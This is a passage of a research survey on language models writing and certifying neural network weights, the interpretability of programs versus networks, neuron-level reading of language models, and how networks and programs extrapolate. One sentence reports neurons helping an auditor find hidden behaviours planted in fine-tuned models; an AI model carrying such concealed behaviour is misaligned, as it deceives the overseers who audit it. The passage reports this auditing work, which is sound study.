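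Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that the order in which a unit adds its terms does not affect the result if the absolute values of those terms, including the bias, sum to at most 2²⁴. The weights and inputs must be whole numbers. No partial sum can then exceed 2²⁴ in absolute value, so every partial sum is exact. If every unit meets this condition, running the network on each possible input proves what it does on all of them. Written networks tend to meet it because their weights are mostly small integers.

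The theorem also covers fractions such as 1/4, after rescaling, but not weights such as 0.01, which have no exact binary form. For networks with such weights, Bhattacharjee and colleagues bound the rounding error. Their network for reading Roman numerals can be off by at most 0.0088, well below the 0.5 needed to change its rounded answer.

Twelve of the 15 networks were certified as exact on a stated domain. One of the 12 first needed a correction because the language model had written a constant in the day-of-week network as 4 instead of 5, which put every date off by a day. A thirteenth network computes income tax to within $1.90. The last two deal with noisy signals, for which no exact answer exists.

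Some domains have too many inputs to test one by one. The Luhn algorithm, a checksum for card numbers, doubles every second digit, adds the two digits of any result above 9, and accepts the number if the resulting digits sum to a multiple of 10. There are 10¹⁶ strings of 16 digits, but each digit contributes between 0 and 9, so the sum can take only 145 values, from 0 to 144. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tracked these 145 values through the network and certified it on all 10¹⁶ strings in about a tenth of a second.

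Their certificates can also show where a network stops working. The shortest-path network gives each node a "closeness", which starts at 4,096 for the source and 0 for all other nodes. In each round, the network takes each neighbour's closeness minus the length of the edge connecting it to the node, and sets the node's closeness to the largest of these values if that is higher than its current closeness. A node's distance from the source is 4,096 minus its final closeness. Closeness cannot fall below 0, so if a node is further away than 4,096, the network wrongly gives its distance as 4,096.

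On a chain of edges of length 5, this limit means that the network should get the 819th node, at distance 4,095, right and the 820th wrong. A run confirmed this. The network had passed every test on graphs of up to 200 nodes, but those tests could not have revealed the limit, because with edges no longer than 5, distances cannot exceed 995.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared their certificates with random testing by altering single weights in their networks. Of the 567 alterations that made a network inexact, the certificates caught every one, while random tests with 20,000 inputs missed 42.

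A language model might simply remember circuits for famous rules, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues generated 30 new specifications with random tables: ten check-digit schemes, ten routing tables, five calendars and five tax schedules. Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, wrote each network in a fresh session, and only its first submission counted. The researchers certified 25 of the 30 networks as exact. The other five, for the tax schedules, stayed within 11 cents of the correct tax at every whole dollar up to $2 million. All 30 passed, because the standard set in advance allowed a tax error of up to $1. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open model, passed 23, or 25 when it could think for longer and run its code.

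These networks are new instances of familiar kinds of rule, so the result is weaker evidence about unfamiliar kinds. A certificate also doesn't detect mistakes in the specification, so a network for an outdated tax schedule would pass just as easily. The guarantee no longer holds if the hardware switches to a less precise number format, as many graphics chips can. In 16-bit arithmetic, the shortest-path network gives wrong answers from the first edge of that chain.

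### What training cannot learn from examples

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained networks of the same design, some of them four times wider, on examples of the same tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the range over three training runs.

| Task | Written | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Card checksum (guessing gives 50%) | 100 | 49.3–51.0 |
| Day of the week, centuries absent from training | 100 | 6.7–15.4 |
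| Roman numerals from 1,000, after training on 1–999 | 100 | 0 |
| Check in chess | 100 | 88.9–89.1 |
| Packet routing | 100 | 98.2–98.5 |
| Validity of a filled Sudoku grid | 100 | 100 |

The comparison is uneven because the language model was given the rule and the trained networks were given only examples. It is useful for showing which rules are hard to recover from examples, and two of these failures have at least a partial mathematical explanation.

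In the day-of-week task, each century digit has its own input, which is 1 when the digit occurs and 0 otherwise. The gradient for a weight is proportional to its input. If an input is 0 for every date in the two training centuries, its weights get no gradient, however many dates from those centuries are used. The weights keep their random starting values, apart from any uniform shrinking that the optimiser applies.

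A related theorem applies to every learner, including a search for programs. Suppose two tax schedules are identical up to $600,000, but one charges ten percentage points more on income above that. A learner that sees only incomes below $500,000 gets the same data from both, so it must give the same answers for both. At $1 million the correct taxes differ by $40,000, so the learner is off by at least $20,000 on one of them. A learner that prefers short programs would favour one schedule, but it could not tell from the data whether that schedule was the right one.

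The card checksum is hard for another reason. If 15 digits of a random 16-digit number are known, exactly one value of the remaining digit makes the number valid, so the chance of validity is 1 in 10 whatever the 15 digits are. A learner therefore cannot start with a partial pattern in a few digits and improve on it.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues extend this to a family of checksums that double different sets of digits. They prove that the gradient is almost the same whichever checksum labelled the data, with differences that shrink exponentially as the numbers get longer. The gradient therefore provides almost no information about which rule to learn. Training on the Luhn checksum alone failed even after 10 million examples, though the theorem doesn't imply that it must, because it is about telling such checksums apart.

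Failed training does not prove that gradient descent cannot find a rule. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had claimed that it could not find the rule in the Sudoku row, but withdrew the claim when a network learned the rule perfectly with better-tuned training.

### Policies and a model checker

A policy is harder to certify than a checksum, because its actions determine which states it encounters next. Gross therefore combines weight-space programming with Storm, a program that computes the probability that a system meets a requirement. The language model receives a formal model of the environment, the requirement and the shape of the network. It writes every weight as a number, along with 5 to 20 sample states and the action the network should take in each. The pipeline runs the network on those states to catch mistakes.

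An optional repair step then gives the language model the states in which its network's action is not optimal. Finally, Storm follows the policy from the starting state through every state the policy can reach and computes the probability of success. If this is too low, the language model receives the result and some of the policy's decisions, edits the weights and tries again.

Gross tested two language models on three small problems: crossing slippery ice, driving a taxi and trading a stock. In all 18 runs, the first version of the network already achieved the highest possible probability of success, which is 0.822 on the ice and 1 in the other two problems. Two of the taxi networks chose an optimal action in only 39% of states, but they still completed both jobs with certainty because their mistakes were in states that did not affect the outcome.

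Gross then gave the six taxi networks a third job that the language models had never seen. Four networks completed it with probability 1, and the other two with probability 0. The two-job problem ends when the second job does, so checking it could not have shown how a network behaves afterwards.

The most informative run tested the safety requirement that, until both jobs are done, the taxi must never carry a passenger with fewer than four units of fuel. One network met this requirement with probability 1, although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of states. The optional repair step raised this figure to 98.4% but lowered the probability of meeting the requirement to 0. This can happen because accuracy counts every state equally, including those the taxi never reaches, while a single bad decision on its actual route can break the requirement. After one round of feedback from Storm,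 the language model restored the probability to 1.

The method needs a complete model of the environment, and the largest in these experiments had 16,496 states. Writing out long tables of numbers also caused errors. Of the language models' 95 answers, 40 had the wrong shape, nearly always because a table that should have had 32 rows had one or two too many or too few. The Python programs in *Spec2Weights* avoid this miscounting.

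### Why not keep the program?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues concede that for a stand-alone rule "the program itself is simpler". Lehmann compared programs with networks on 20 unpublished puzzle games. The four strongest language models read each game's source code and wrote either a Python player or the weights of a network with a fixed design. When the models received feedback, their Python players succeeded in 97–100% of attempts at new levels, and their networks in 33–56%.

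When the language models could also design the network, they reached 68–90%. Ordinary numerical code under the same limits on loops and computation still did better, reaching 91% compared with the networks' average of 79%. The programs were also faster. On a processor core, a Python player took 0.8 milliseconds per move, while a typical network of this kind took 36 milliseconds.

The harder part of writing a network was usually expressing a known solution in weights rather than understanding the game. In a single attempt without feedback, a language model's network solved at least half of the new levels only in games where the same model's Python player also did.

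Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, found a similar pattern across 42 tasks scored from 0 to 1. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.86 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.83 on writing networks from scratch, while a weaker model, DeepSeek v4-flash, scored 0. But no model exceeded 0.24 on compressing existing networks without data. Strong language models can evidently turn a program into weights, but they are not as good at working with weights produced by training.

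Writing a network still makes sense where the surrounding system requires one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues mention chips that run only networks, test beds where researchers need a known right answer, and models that mix learned and exact parts. Gross adds that existing tools for checking neural policies work on written networks.

Lehmann's experiments suggest that a written network is a poor starting point for training. On six of the games, further training with PPO cut the success rate of the fixed-design networks from 50% to 1%, and even the gentlest updates that Lehmann tried left it at only 22–25%. The written weights were so delicate that random noise of about a ten-millionth of their typical size lowered success from 51% to 31%. Lehmann also trained GPT-6 Astra's own designs from random weights to imitate a program that could already solve the levels. These networks succeeded 1% of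 the time, compared with 89% for the same designs with the weights that Astra had written.

Yet the KBANN networks of 1994 began as written rules and improved with training. They learned from DNA sequences labelled with the correct answer, whereas Lehmann trained written weights further using rewards for completing a level and, in some runs, for getting closer to completing it. Lehmann's result is therefore evidence against refining written weights by reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show whether training on labelled examples would improve them.

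## Are programs easier for people to understand than networks?

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguishes meanings of "interpretable" that earlier work had conflated. A model is simulatable if a person can take an input, work through every step of the calculation and reach the output in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each of its parts, such as an input or a weight, has a meaning that a person can state. People who rely on a model usually also need to predict where it will go wrong and correct it there. A model can be simulatable or decomposable without making this possible, so experiments have to measure separately whether people can do it.

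The TORCS steering program is simulatable because a reader can compute the command from the car's last five positions with three multiplications and a few sums. A decision tree with 4,096 leaves is harder to classify. If the tree is balanced, each input passes through only 12 tests, which a person can trace in a minute. But to work out when the tree brakes, that person must find every leaf that brakes and combine the tests leading to each one. Lipton noticed this difference and suggested two versions of simulatability, one based on the length of a single calculation and the other on the size of the whole model. A short program satisfies both, but the large tree satisfies only the first. Lipton adds that a compact neural network can be more transparent than a deep tree or a long list of rules.

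Rudin (2019) argues for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. If an explanation matched a complicated model everywhere, nobody would need the original, and an explanation that matches on 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%. Rudin also denies that readable models must be less accurate. For example, a list of three rules can predict re-arrest from a person's age, sex and number of earlier offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary score that can draw on more than 130 factors.

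Rudin's argument applies when a distilled model is used to explain a network. TREPAN's decision trees, for example, did not always agree with their networks, so their explanations were sometimes wrong. The argument does not apply when a distilled program replaces the network, because the program then makes the decisions, though it may perform worse than the network did.

### What people do with readable models

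*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested whether readable models help people in practice. Its preregistered experiments had 3,800 participants in total. In the main task, people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model that used either two features or eight. Some participants saw the model's coefficients, and others saw only its inputs and output. The predictions were the same in every condition, so any difference in behaviour came from what people could see.

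Participants who saw the two-feature formula were better at predicting the model's output, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. When the model made a large mistake, people who could see the coefficients were worse at correcting it than people who saw a black box. For instance, the model's price for an apartment with three bathrooms but only one bedroom was too high because it included the usual amount for every bathroom. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula overloaded people with information, so they paid less attention to the odd apartment.

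These participants were members of the public working quickly through a list of apartments, so their results may not apply to an engineer who spends a week on one controller. But experts did badly in another experiment. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann showed 62 people rules for an agent playing capture the flag on a grid. The rules were in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "always stay away from the opponent until you hold the flag". Participants saw the rules as formulas, near-English text or decision trees, and had to judge whether an agent that obeyed them would stay safe and complete its task.

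On average, participants were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. They tended to approve whatever they read, which made them more accurate on valid specifications and less accurate on invalid ones. Familiarity with formal methods affected accuracy, but participants who had it were especially overconfident. Overall, people were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

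Checking a specification is harder than tracing a program. A program gives one action for each input, while a specification allows many possible runs, and the reader has to imagine the one that goes wrong. The result still matters for programmatic policies because a proof does not reveal mistakes in the specification. Both experiments are evidence against the assumption that people will spot mistakes in anything written in a readable form. Neither compared a program with a neural network, so they do not show whether people would do better or worse with a network.

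### Scoring policies without human readers

User studies are slow and expensive, so Kohler and colleagues looked for substitutes. They rewrote the policies they had distilled from expert networks in a common form, plain Python with the loops and library calls unrolled, so that a matrix multiplication involving thousands of sums wouldn't count as one short instruction. They then measured each program's size in bytes and the time it took to choose an action. These two measures roughly correspond to Lipton's two versions of simulatability.

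These measures led to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies. No type of policy gave the best trade-off between performance and interpretability on every task, and in some cases the simpler policy also performed better. However, the measures cannot detect the problem that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found. The two-feature apartment formula would get an excellent score, because the measures cover only how much work it takes to run a model, not what the reader then does.

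Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023) tried a more direct test in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*. A language model receives a program and a description of its DSL, and explains the program in ordinary English. A second language model tries to reconstruct the program from the explanation alone. The score measures how similarly the reconstructed program and the original behave. Bashir and colleagues applied the test to synthesised and human-written policies for a real-time strategy game, and to obfuscated versions of the same programs. The obfuscated versions consistently scored lower.

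Programs that can be summarised get a higher score, which makes the score closer to a measure of understanding than a byte count is. But a language model reads the programs, not a person. As language models improve, they will be able to summarise more convoluted programs and reconstruct them from the summaries, so a high score will become weaker evidence that a person could follow the program.

### How hard it is to answer a question about a model

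Another approach is to measure how much computation it takes to explain a decision, without involving human readers. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) did this in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* for models whose inputs and outputs are all yes or no. They asked, for example, whether some of the input's features are enough to determine the output, whatever values the others take. Researchers call such a set a sufficient reason.

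The rule from the worked example shows the idea, although its inputs are integers. It takes action a if f1 is at least 3 and f2 is at least 2. In state (3, 1), f2 = 1 is a sufficient reason for action b because no value of f1 can change the decision. It is not a sufficient reason for the faulty network with the weight of 0.99, which takes action a in state (14, 1).

For a decision tree, one can check a proposed reason by deleting every branch that contradicts the fixed features and looking at the remaining leaves. If they all give the same answer, the reason is sufficient. This takes time proportional to the size of the tree. A linear model is just as easy to check. One can set each free feature to the value that most favors a different answer and see whether the current answer holds. This method fails for a network with hidden layers, because the worst value of one feature can depend on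 the values of the others.

Barceló and colleagues also considered finding the smallest sufficient reason and counting how many settings of the free features give a chosen answer. "Polynomial" in the table means the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these features settle the answer? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
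| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many settings of the free features give this answer? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

For a coNP-complete question, a single counterexample is quick to check, but no known method can always confirm quickly that none exists. Σ₂ᵖ is one level higher, because the search for a small reason has to solve such a problem for each candidate. The network is never easier than the other two models, and it is strictly harder on the first two questions under standard complexity-theory assumptions. Trees are easier than linear models on one question and harder on another, so these results don't give a single ranking of the models by simplicity.

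It is no longer safe to read such labels as meaning that the worst cases take exponential time, as people often do. AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reported that in October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their AI models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, the best-known formal statement of that expectation. The ranking in the table does not depend on the hypothesis, since a problem can take less than exponential time and still have no polynomial-time method.

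The results cover only trees and linear models, so they don't show that programs in general are easier to explain than networks. For a logic gate network, checking whether an empty set of features settles the answer means checking whether the circuit always gives the same output, which is coNP-complete for Boolean circuits. By this measure, a circuit is as hard to explain as a ReLU network, although every gate in it is readable. If a language allows unlimited loops and memory, no algorithm can answer such questions for all programs. Short racing programs are easy to analyse because their grammar allows neither.

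*Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) shows that how hard a model's decisions are to explain depends on the data as well as the model. A sufficient reason has to hold for every setting of the features it leaves out, including absurd ones such as a retired five-year-old. An explanation may therefore include features only to rule out people who don't exist. Adding a detector that rejects implausible inputs avoids this. But if the detector is a neural network, finding a sufficient reason becomes hard even for a small decision tree, because it requires working out which inputs the detector would accept. A readable model can therefore lose its advantage when it is complicated to describe which inputs are plausible.

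### Reading the network instead

The case for replacing networks rests on the assumption that their parts mean little to a person. Much of the evidence came from polysemantic neurons, which seem to respond to unrelated things. One such neuron, in the early image-recognition network Inception v1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore stopped studying neurons directly and trained a second network, often a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the first one's activity as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once.

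Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that this detour was mostly unnecessary. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped find the original examples. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks that the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share. The last layer of Inception v1 had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping the size and training data the same, and found 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

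The essay examines the language model Qwen3-32B and treats each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, calling each a pole. Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Many apparent mixtures turn out to have grown by association. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The percentages depend on how closely related two meanings must be to count as one and on how many weak activations are included. Cammarata acknowledges this and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

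*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, tested the claim more exactly. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token (a word or part of one) to a few of many small subnetworks. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those subnetworks raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents then ran experiments on neurons and wrote a short description of each. Given the description, another model predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy.

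That figure comes from a comparison with random text, which is an easy test because anyone told that a neuron responds to Colorado could pick out the passages about Colorado. A harder test used the descriptions to simulate a neuron token by token where it fires strongly. The simulation recovered 73% of the recoverable damage caused by removing the neuron. Tigges and colleagues report that some neurons really are polysemantic.

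Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. They interpreted these additions with the J-lens, a technique for reading out the concepts that a model represents in its intermediate layers (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the Gospel of John. The neuron adds "John" in both cases, a connection that an automatic description of when it fires had missed.

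In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. When they examined how models recall facts, they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, by the same two researchers, puts this work to practical use by detecting harmful text with neurons. The neurons generally did better than keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. This is a point in favour of reading networks, since the apartment formula failed to help people find a model's faults.

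### From readable neurons to a readable algorithm

A person can understand every part of a machine without being able to predict what it will do. The largest logic gate networks are the clearest example. They are decomposable, because a person can read every gate, but they are far too big to be simulatable.

Language models have the same problem of scale. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the pruning test on 23 open models, from 270 million to 35 billion parameters, to find how many neurons each needed per token to keep the rise in error within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At one second per neuron, a person would need more than three days to examine those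 used for a single token. The number also rose with size in the three other families of dense (non-mixture-of-experts) models, though only 1.4-fold in one of them.

The reply also questions how widely the original figure applies, because Tigges and colleagues left one subnetwork, which is active for every token, out of their pruning. When its neurons are counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, compared with the 7.8% they reported for the selected subnetworks. These large counts make it hard to treat a list of labelled neurons as an algorithm. They are not a reason to go back to sparse autoencoders, though, because *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation just as sparsely.

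Labels are also approximate, and small errors can matter. In the network with the 0.99 weight, "f1 is at least 3" describes g1 almost perfectly for small integers, but someone who relied on that label would not foresee the wrong action in state (14, 1). The line of code avoids this problem because it specifies the computation exactly.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, makes a related objection to the neuron studies. People want to interpret models partly to anticipate bad behaviour in situations that nobody has tried, so an explanation should predict what happens on unusual inputs. The post suggests jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes a simple minimum standard, which is that the explanation should be more informative about the model's behaviour than just reading the prompt.

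Other specialists doubt that the new findings change much. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings, *Media Monitor* reports. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because Hilton's is about how a whole model works and Cammarata's is about whether single neurons have a main function. Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds it interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the overall picture. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that Nanda's team had already moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to safety problems on which they could measure progress. Cammarata agrees that researchers still don't know how much combinations of neurons matter.

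A short program shows both its parts and how they combine. The neuron studies of language models have so far made more progress on the parts than on how they combine. Some researchers are working on the combinations by training transformers in which most weights are zero, or by turning an interpretation of a model into a proof about its behaviour.

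## Do programs extrapolate where networks fail?

Learning theory usually gives a stronger guarantee for short programs than for large networks. That guarantee doesn't cover extrapolation, although people often cite it as a reason to expect programs to extrapolate.

### What a short program guarantees

Suppose a learner chooses among programs that fit into k bits, so there are at most 2ᵏ of them. Take one program, fixed in advance, and test it on n independent examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its true error rate exceeds its error rate on the examples by more than e is at most exp(−2ne²). But the learner picks its program after seeing the examples, so the limit has to hold for all the programs at once. Adding up the 2ᵏ probabilities, setting the total equal to d and solving for e gives:

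```
2^k * exp(-2 * n * e^2) = d
e = sqrt((k * ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / (2 * n))
```

For programs of 200 bits (25 bytes), 10,000 examples and d = 0.05, k ln 2 is 138.6, ln(1/d) is 3.0 and e is about 0.084. So if the chosen program gets 2% of the examples wrong, its true error rate is at most 10.4%, with 95% confidence. For a full connection between two layers of 600 units, with 32 bits for each of its 360,000 weights, the same formula gives an e of about 20, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Large networks often do well on new data anyway, but this argument doesn't explain why.

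The bound assumes that new examples come from the same distribution as the old ones. Take the rule from the worked example again, and suppose that all the training states have values from 0 to 10. This program fits them perfectly too:

`return a if (f1 >= 3 and f2 >= 2) or f1 >= 14 else b`

This rule is only one clause longer than the correct one, so it gets almost the same guarantee, even though it is wrong in state (14, 1). The two tax schedules of Bhattacharjee and colleagues, which agreed on every income in the training data, illustrate the same limit. The bound applies even less directly to policies, because the states along a lap depend on one another and on how the policy drives.

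Simplicity alone therefore doesn't explain extrapolation. Simplicity helps if it excludes rules that fit the training data but fail elsewhere, and that depends on the task.

### How a network continues beyond its data

A ReLU network consists of finitely many linear pieces, so its output must follow a straight line far enough from the origin. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that this happens almost as soon as the inputs leave the training range. They trained networks on nonlinear functions and fitted straight lines to the predictions along directions leading outwards from the origin, beyond the training data. The lines always explained more than 99% of the variation.

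They also proved a version of this for infinitely wide two-layer networks trained in infinitely small steps. At distance t from the origin in a given direction, the network's slope differs from a constant by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/t. In experiments, networks of ordinary sizes behaved the same way.

Suppose a network trained on x² for inputs from −1 to 1 has the correct value, 1, and the correct slope, 2, at x = 1. If its output continues in a straight line from there, it predicts 5 at x = 3, where the answer is 9, and 19 at x = 10, where the answer is 100. The faulty network with the weight of 0.99 has a milder form of this problem. Its step should stay flat above f1 = 3, which a straight line can do only if its slope is exactly zero, but training produced a slope of 0.01.

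Networks can extrapolate a linear function if the training data covers every direction from the origin. In the experiments, errors were much larger when one input was constant throughout training, or when some inputs were always negative. Xu and colleagues link this to spurious correlations. If every camel in a photo collection stands in a desert, the data lacks some combinations of features, and the network may get those wrong.

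Yet some networks do extrapolate on harder problems. Many of these are graph neural networks, which apply the same small network to every connection in a graph and then combine the results at each node. Xu and colleagues explain their success with the Bellman–Ford algorithm for shortest paths. In each round, it updates the distance to every node u:

```
new distance to u = smallest value, over all neighbours v of u,
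                    of (old distance to v + length of the edge from v to u)
```

If the graph network combines results by taking their minimum, the small network inside it only has to learn addition, which is linear. Most graph networks sum the results instead, so the small network has to make up for the missing minimum with a nonlinear function, which it will probably not extrapolate. Both designs can do well on graphs like those in training, but the design with the minimum did much better on graphs with new sizes, structures and edge lengths.

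Xu and colleagues call this match "linear algorithmic alignment". The designer builds the nonlinear steps into the architecture, so the network only has to learn nearly linear ones. The designer can also put the nonlinearity into the inputs. To predict how bodies move under gravity, Xu and colleagues gave a network, for each of the other bodies, its mass times its displacement divided by the cube of its distance. These inputs contained no new information, but they made extrapolation to unseen masses and distances more accurate.

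On this account, a program can extrapolate for the same reason, because its language already contains operations such as minimum, comparison and loops. Whoever designs the language or the network has to know which operations the task needs. Even with alignment, extrapolation requires suitable training data. The shortest-path networks extrapolated worse when trained on very sparse or very dense graphs.

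### Networks that run algorithms exactly

Even a well-aligned network has to repeat its step many times on a large graph, so small errors can build up. *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) addresses this by forcing a graph network to return to one of a few fixed states after every step. At each step, a node receives a message from exactly one neighbour, whereas ordinary attention averages over the neighbours and its weights become more spread out as graphs grow.

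Numbers such as edge lengths stay outside these states. The network can use them to break ties between equally important neighbours. It can also keep them, add them up, increase them by one or pass them on, without having to learn arithmetic.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained on graphs with at most 16 nodes and tested on graphs with up to 1,600. The table gives the percentage of graphs on which the whole answer was right. The Pointer Graph Network is the stronger of their two main baselines.

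| Task | Pointer Graph Network, 16 nodes | Pointer Graph Network, 1,600 nodes | Discrete network, both sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Depth-first search | 19.9 | 0 | 100 |
| Shortest paths | 89.5 | 0 | 100 |
| Minimum spanning tree | 69.9 | 0 | 100 |
| Maximal independent set | 98.6 | 5.2 | 100 |
| Eccentricity | 100 | 83.0 | 100 |

The baseline's zeros are partly due to the strict scoring. On breadth-first search, which explores a graph in layers outwards from a starting node, the baseline still got 98.5% of nodes right at the largest size, which leaves about 24 wrong nodes in each graph of 1,600. Without the fixed states, the new design did no better than the baselines.

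Besides testing the discrete network, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova checked every possible state change against the algorithm. This was feasible because a node's next state depends only on its current state and one message, and there are few of each. They also checked how the network chooses between neighbours. Together, the two checks guarantee correct answers on graphs of any size.

However, the training data included the algorithm's intermediate states at every step, and the algorithm also determined how many steps the network ran. The result is therefore strong evidence that a network can learn to run a known algorithm exactly, but no evidence that it can discover one. When the researchers withheld the intermediate states for breadth-first search, no network reached a perfect score even on validation data. The best ones used their states to number the layers around the starting node, and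 made errors when there were more layers than they could number.

Using fewer states does help a network extrapolate. A network with many states can give each layer of a small graph its own state, and so get small graphs right without learning the general rule. For a network with only two node states and two edge states, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova argue that perfect results on sufficiently varied validation data would imply that it works on graphs of any size.

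*Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) trains networks with less information. The learner moves around an unlimited grid, where it reads one cell at a time, writes a symbol and takes a step. It learns from recordings of an expert doing a task such as schoolbook addition. The recordings contain what the expert read, wrote and did next, but not the expert's internal state.

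Small networks learned to add numbers with 5,000 digits from 25 recordings of binary additions with at most three digits. They learned to multiply numbers with 1,000 digits from 100 recordings of binary multiplications with at most five digits. These were the longest numbers tested. Adding two 5,000-digit numbers made up entirely of ones takes 50,070,010 steps, and several networks got every step right. The tests included such repetitive numbers because an earlier design, the Neural GPU, had done well on long random numbers but failed on repetitive ones.

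Most of the experiments used a new kind of network that multiplies its memory by a matrix chosen according to the symbol it reads. But two standard kinds of recurrent network reached the same limits on both binary tasks. So an ordinary network can extrapolate very far if it has unlimited external memory and is shown how the expert works. The one-cell view probably also matters, because a step in the middle of a 5,000-digit sum looks like a step in a short one.

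The recordings alone did not determine the right algorithm. Papazov and colleagues constructed a controller with 14 states that copies the expert on every binary addition of up to three digits but stops too early on longer numbers. The expert needs 11 states, so a search for the smallest controller would reject this one. Networks with room for 22 or 33 states were large enough to represent it, yet five of the six configurations of those sizes extrapolated to the test limit. Gradient descent evidently tended to find the right algorithm, although nobody yet knows why, and its success varied with the training schedule.

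Longer tests could not have settled the matter in general either, because Papazov and colleagues prove that no algorithm can take any two such controllers and compute an input length up to which testing would be enough. They instead extracted small state machines from several trained networks and proved that these machines carry out the intended algorithms on inputs of any length. GPT-6 Astra wrote the proofs. One type of extracted machine simulates any binary Turing machine, although the network had trained on only five. The proofs extend to the networks themselves if their memory always follows the extracted machine, which the experiments support but do not prove.

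### A formula for dark matter

All of those tasks had a known algorithm, but in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) looked for an unknown formula. They used a simulation of the universe containing 215,854 halos (clumps of dark matter) and tried to predict the overdensity at each one, which is how much the density there exceeds the average, as a fraction of the average.

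The researchers first trained a graph network. One part computes a message from each nearby halo, and another turns the sum of these messages into a prediction. A penalty pushed the network to use as few numbers as possible in each message, and it used just one. Symbolic regression then searched for a short formula to replace each part, weighing accuracy against complexity. Finally, the researchers refitted the constants to the original data.

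Splitting the problem makes the search much smaller. If each of two parts has a billion candidate formulas, searching for both together means considering 10¹⁸ combinations, whereas searching separately means considering two billion formulas. The result, with M for mass and C1 to C7 for fitted constants, was:

```
e = sum over other halos j of (C4 + M_j) / (C5 + (C6 * distance to j)^C7)
overdensity = C1 + e / (C2 + C3 * own mass)
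```

To test extrapolation, Cranmer and colleagues removed every halo with an overdensity above 1, a fifth of the data, and repeated the procedure. They obtained a formula of the same form. The table gives the average absolute errors.

| Model | Halos used in training | Held-out halos |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The network was more accurate on the training data, but its error more than doubled on the held-out halos, while the formula's rose by 10%. Some rise in absolute error is expected because the held-out values are larger. The formula clearly extrapolated better, and distillation cannot explain its advantage, since it was distilled from the same network it outperformed. But this result comes from one split of one simulation. Gravity also suits this kind of formula particularly well, and the network shared the most important piece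 of the formula's structure, the sum over other halos.

### Policies with loops

Advocates of programmatic policies expected loops to help them extrapolate where networks fail. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize* (Inala, Bastani and colleagues, 2020) proposed writing policies as state machines. Such a policy is always in one of a few modes, each with its own action, and it switches modes when its observations meet a given condition.

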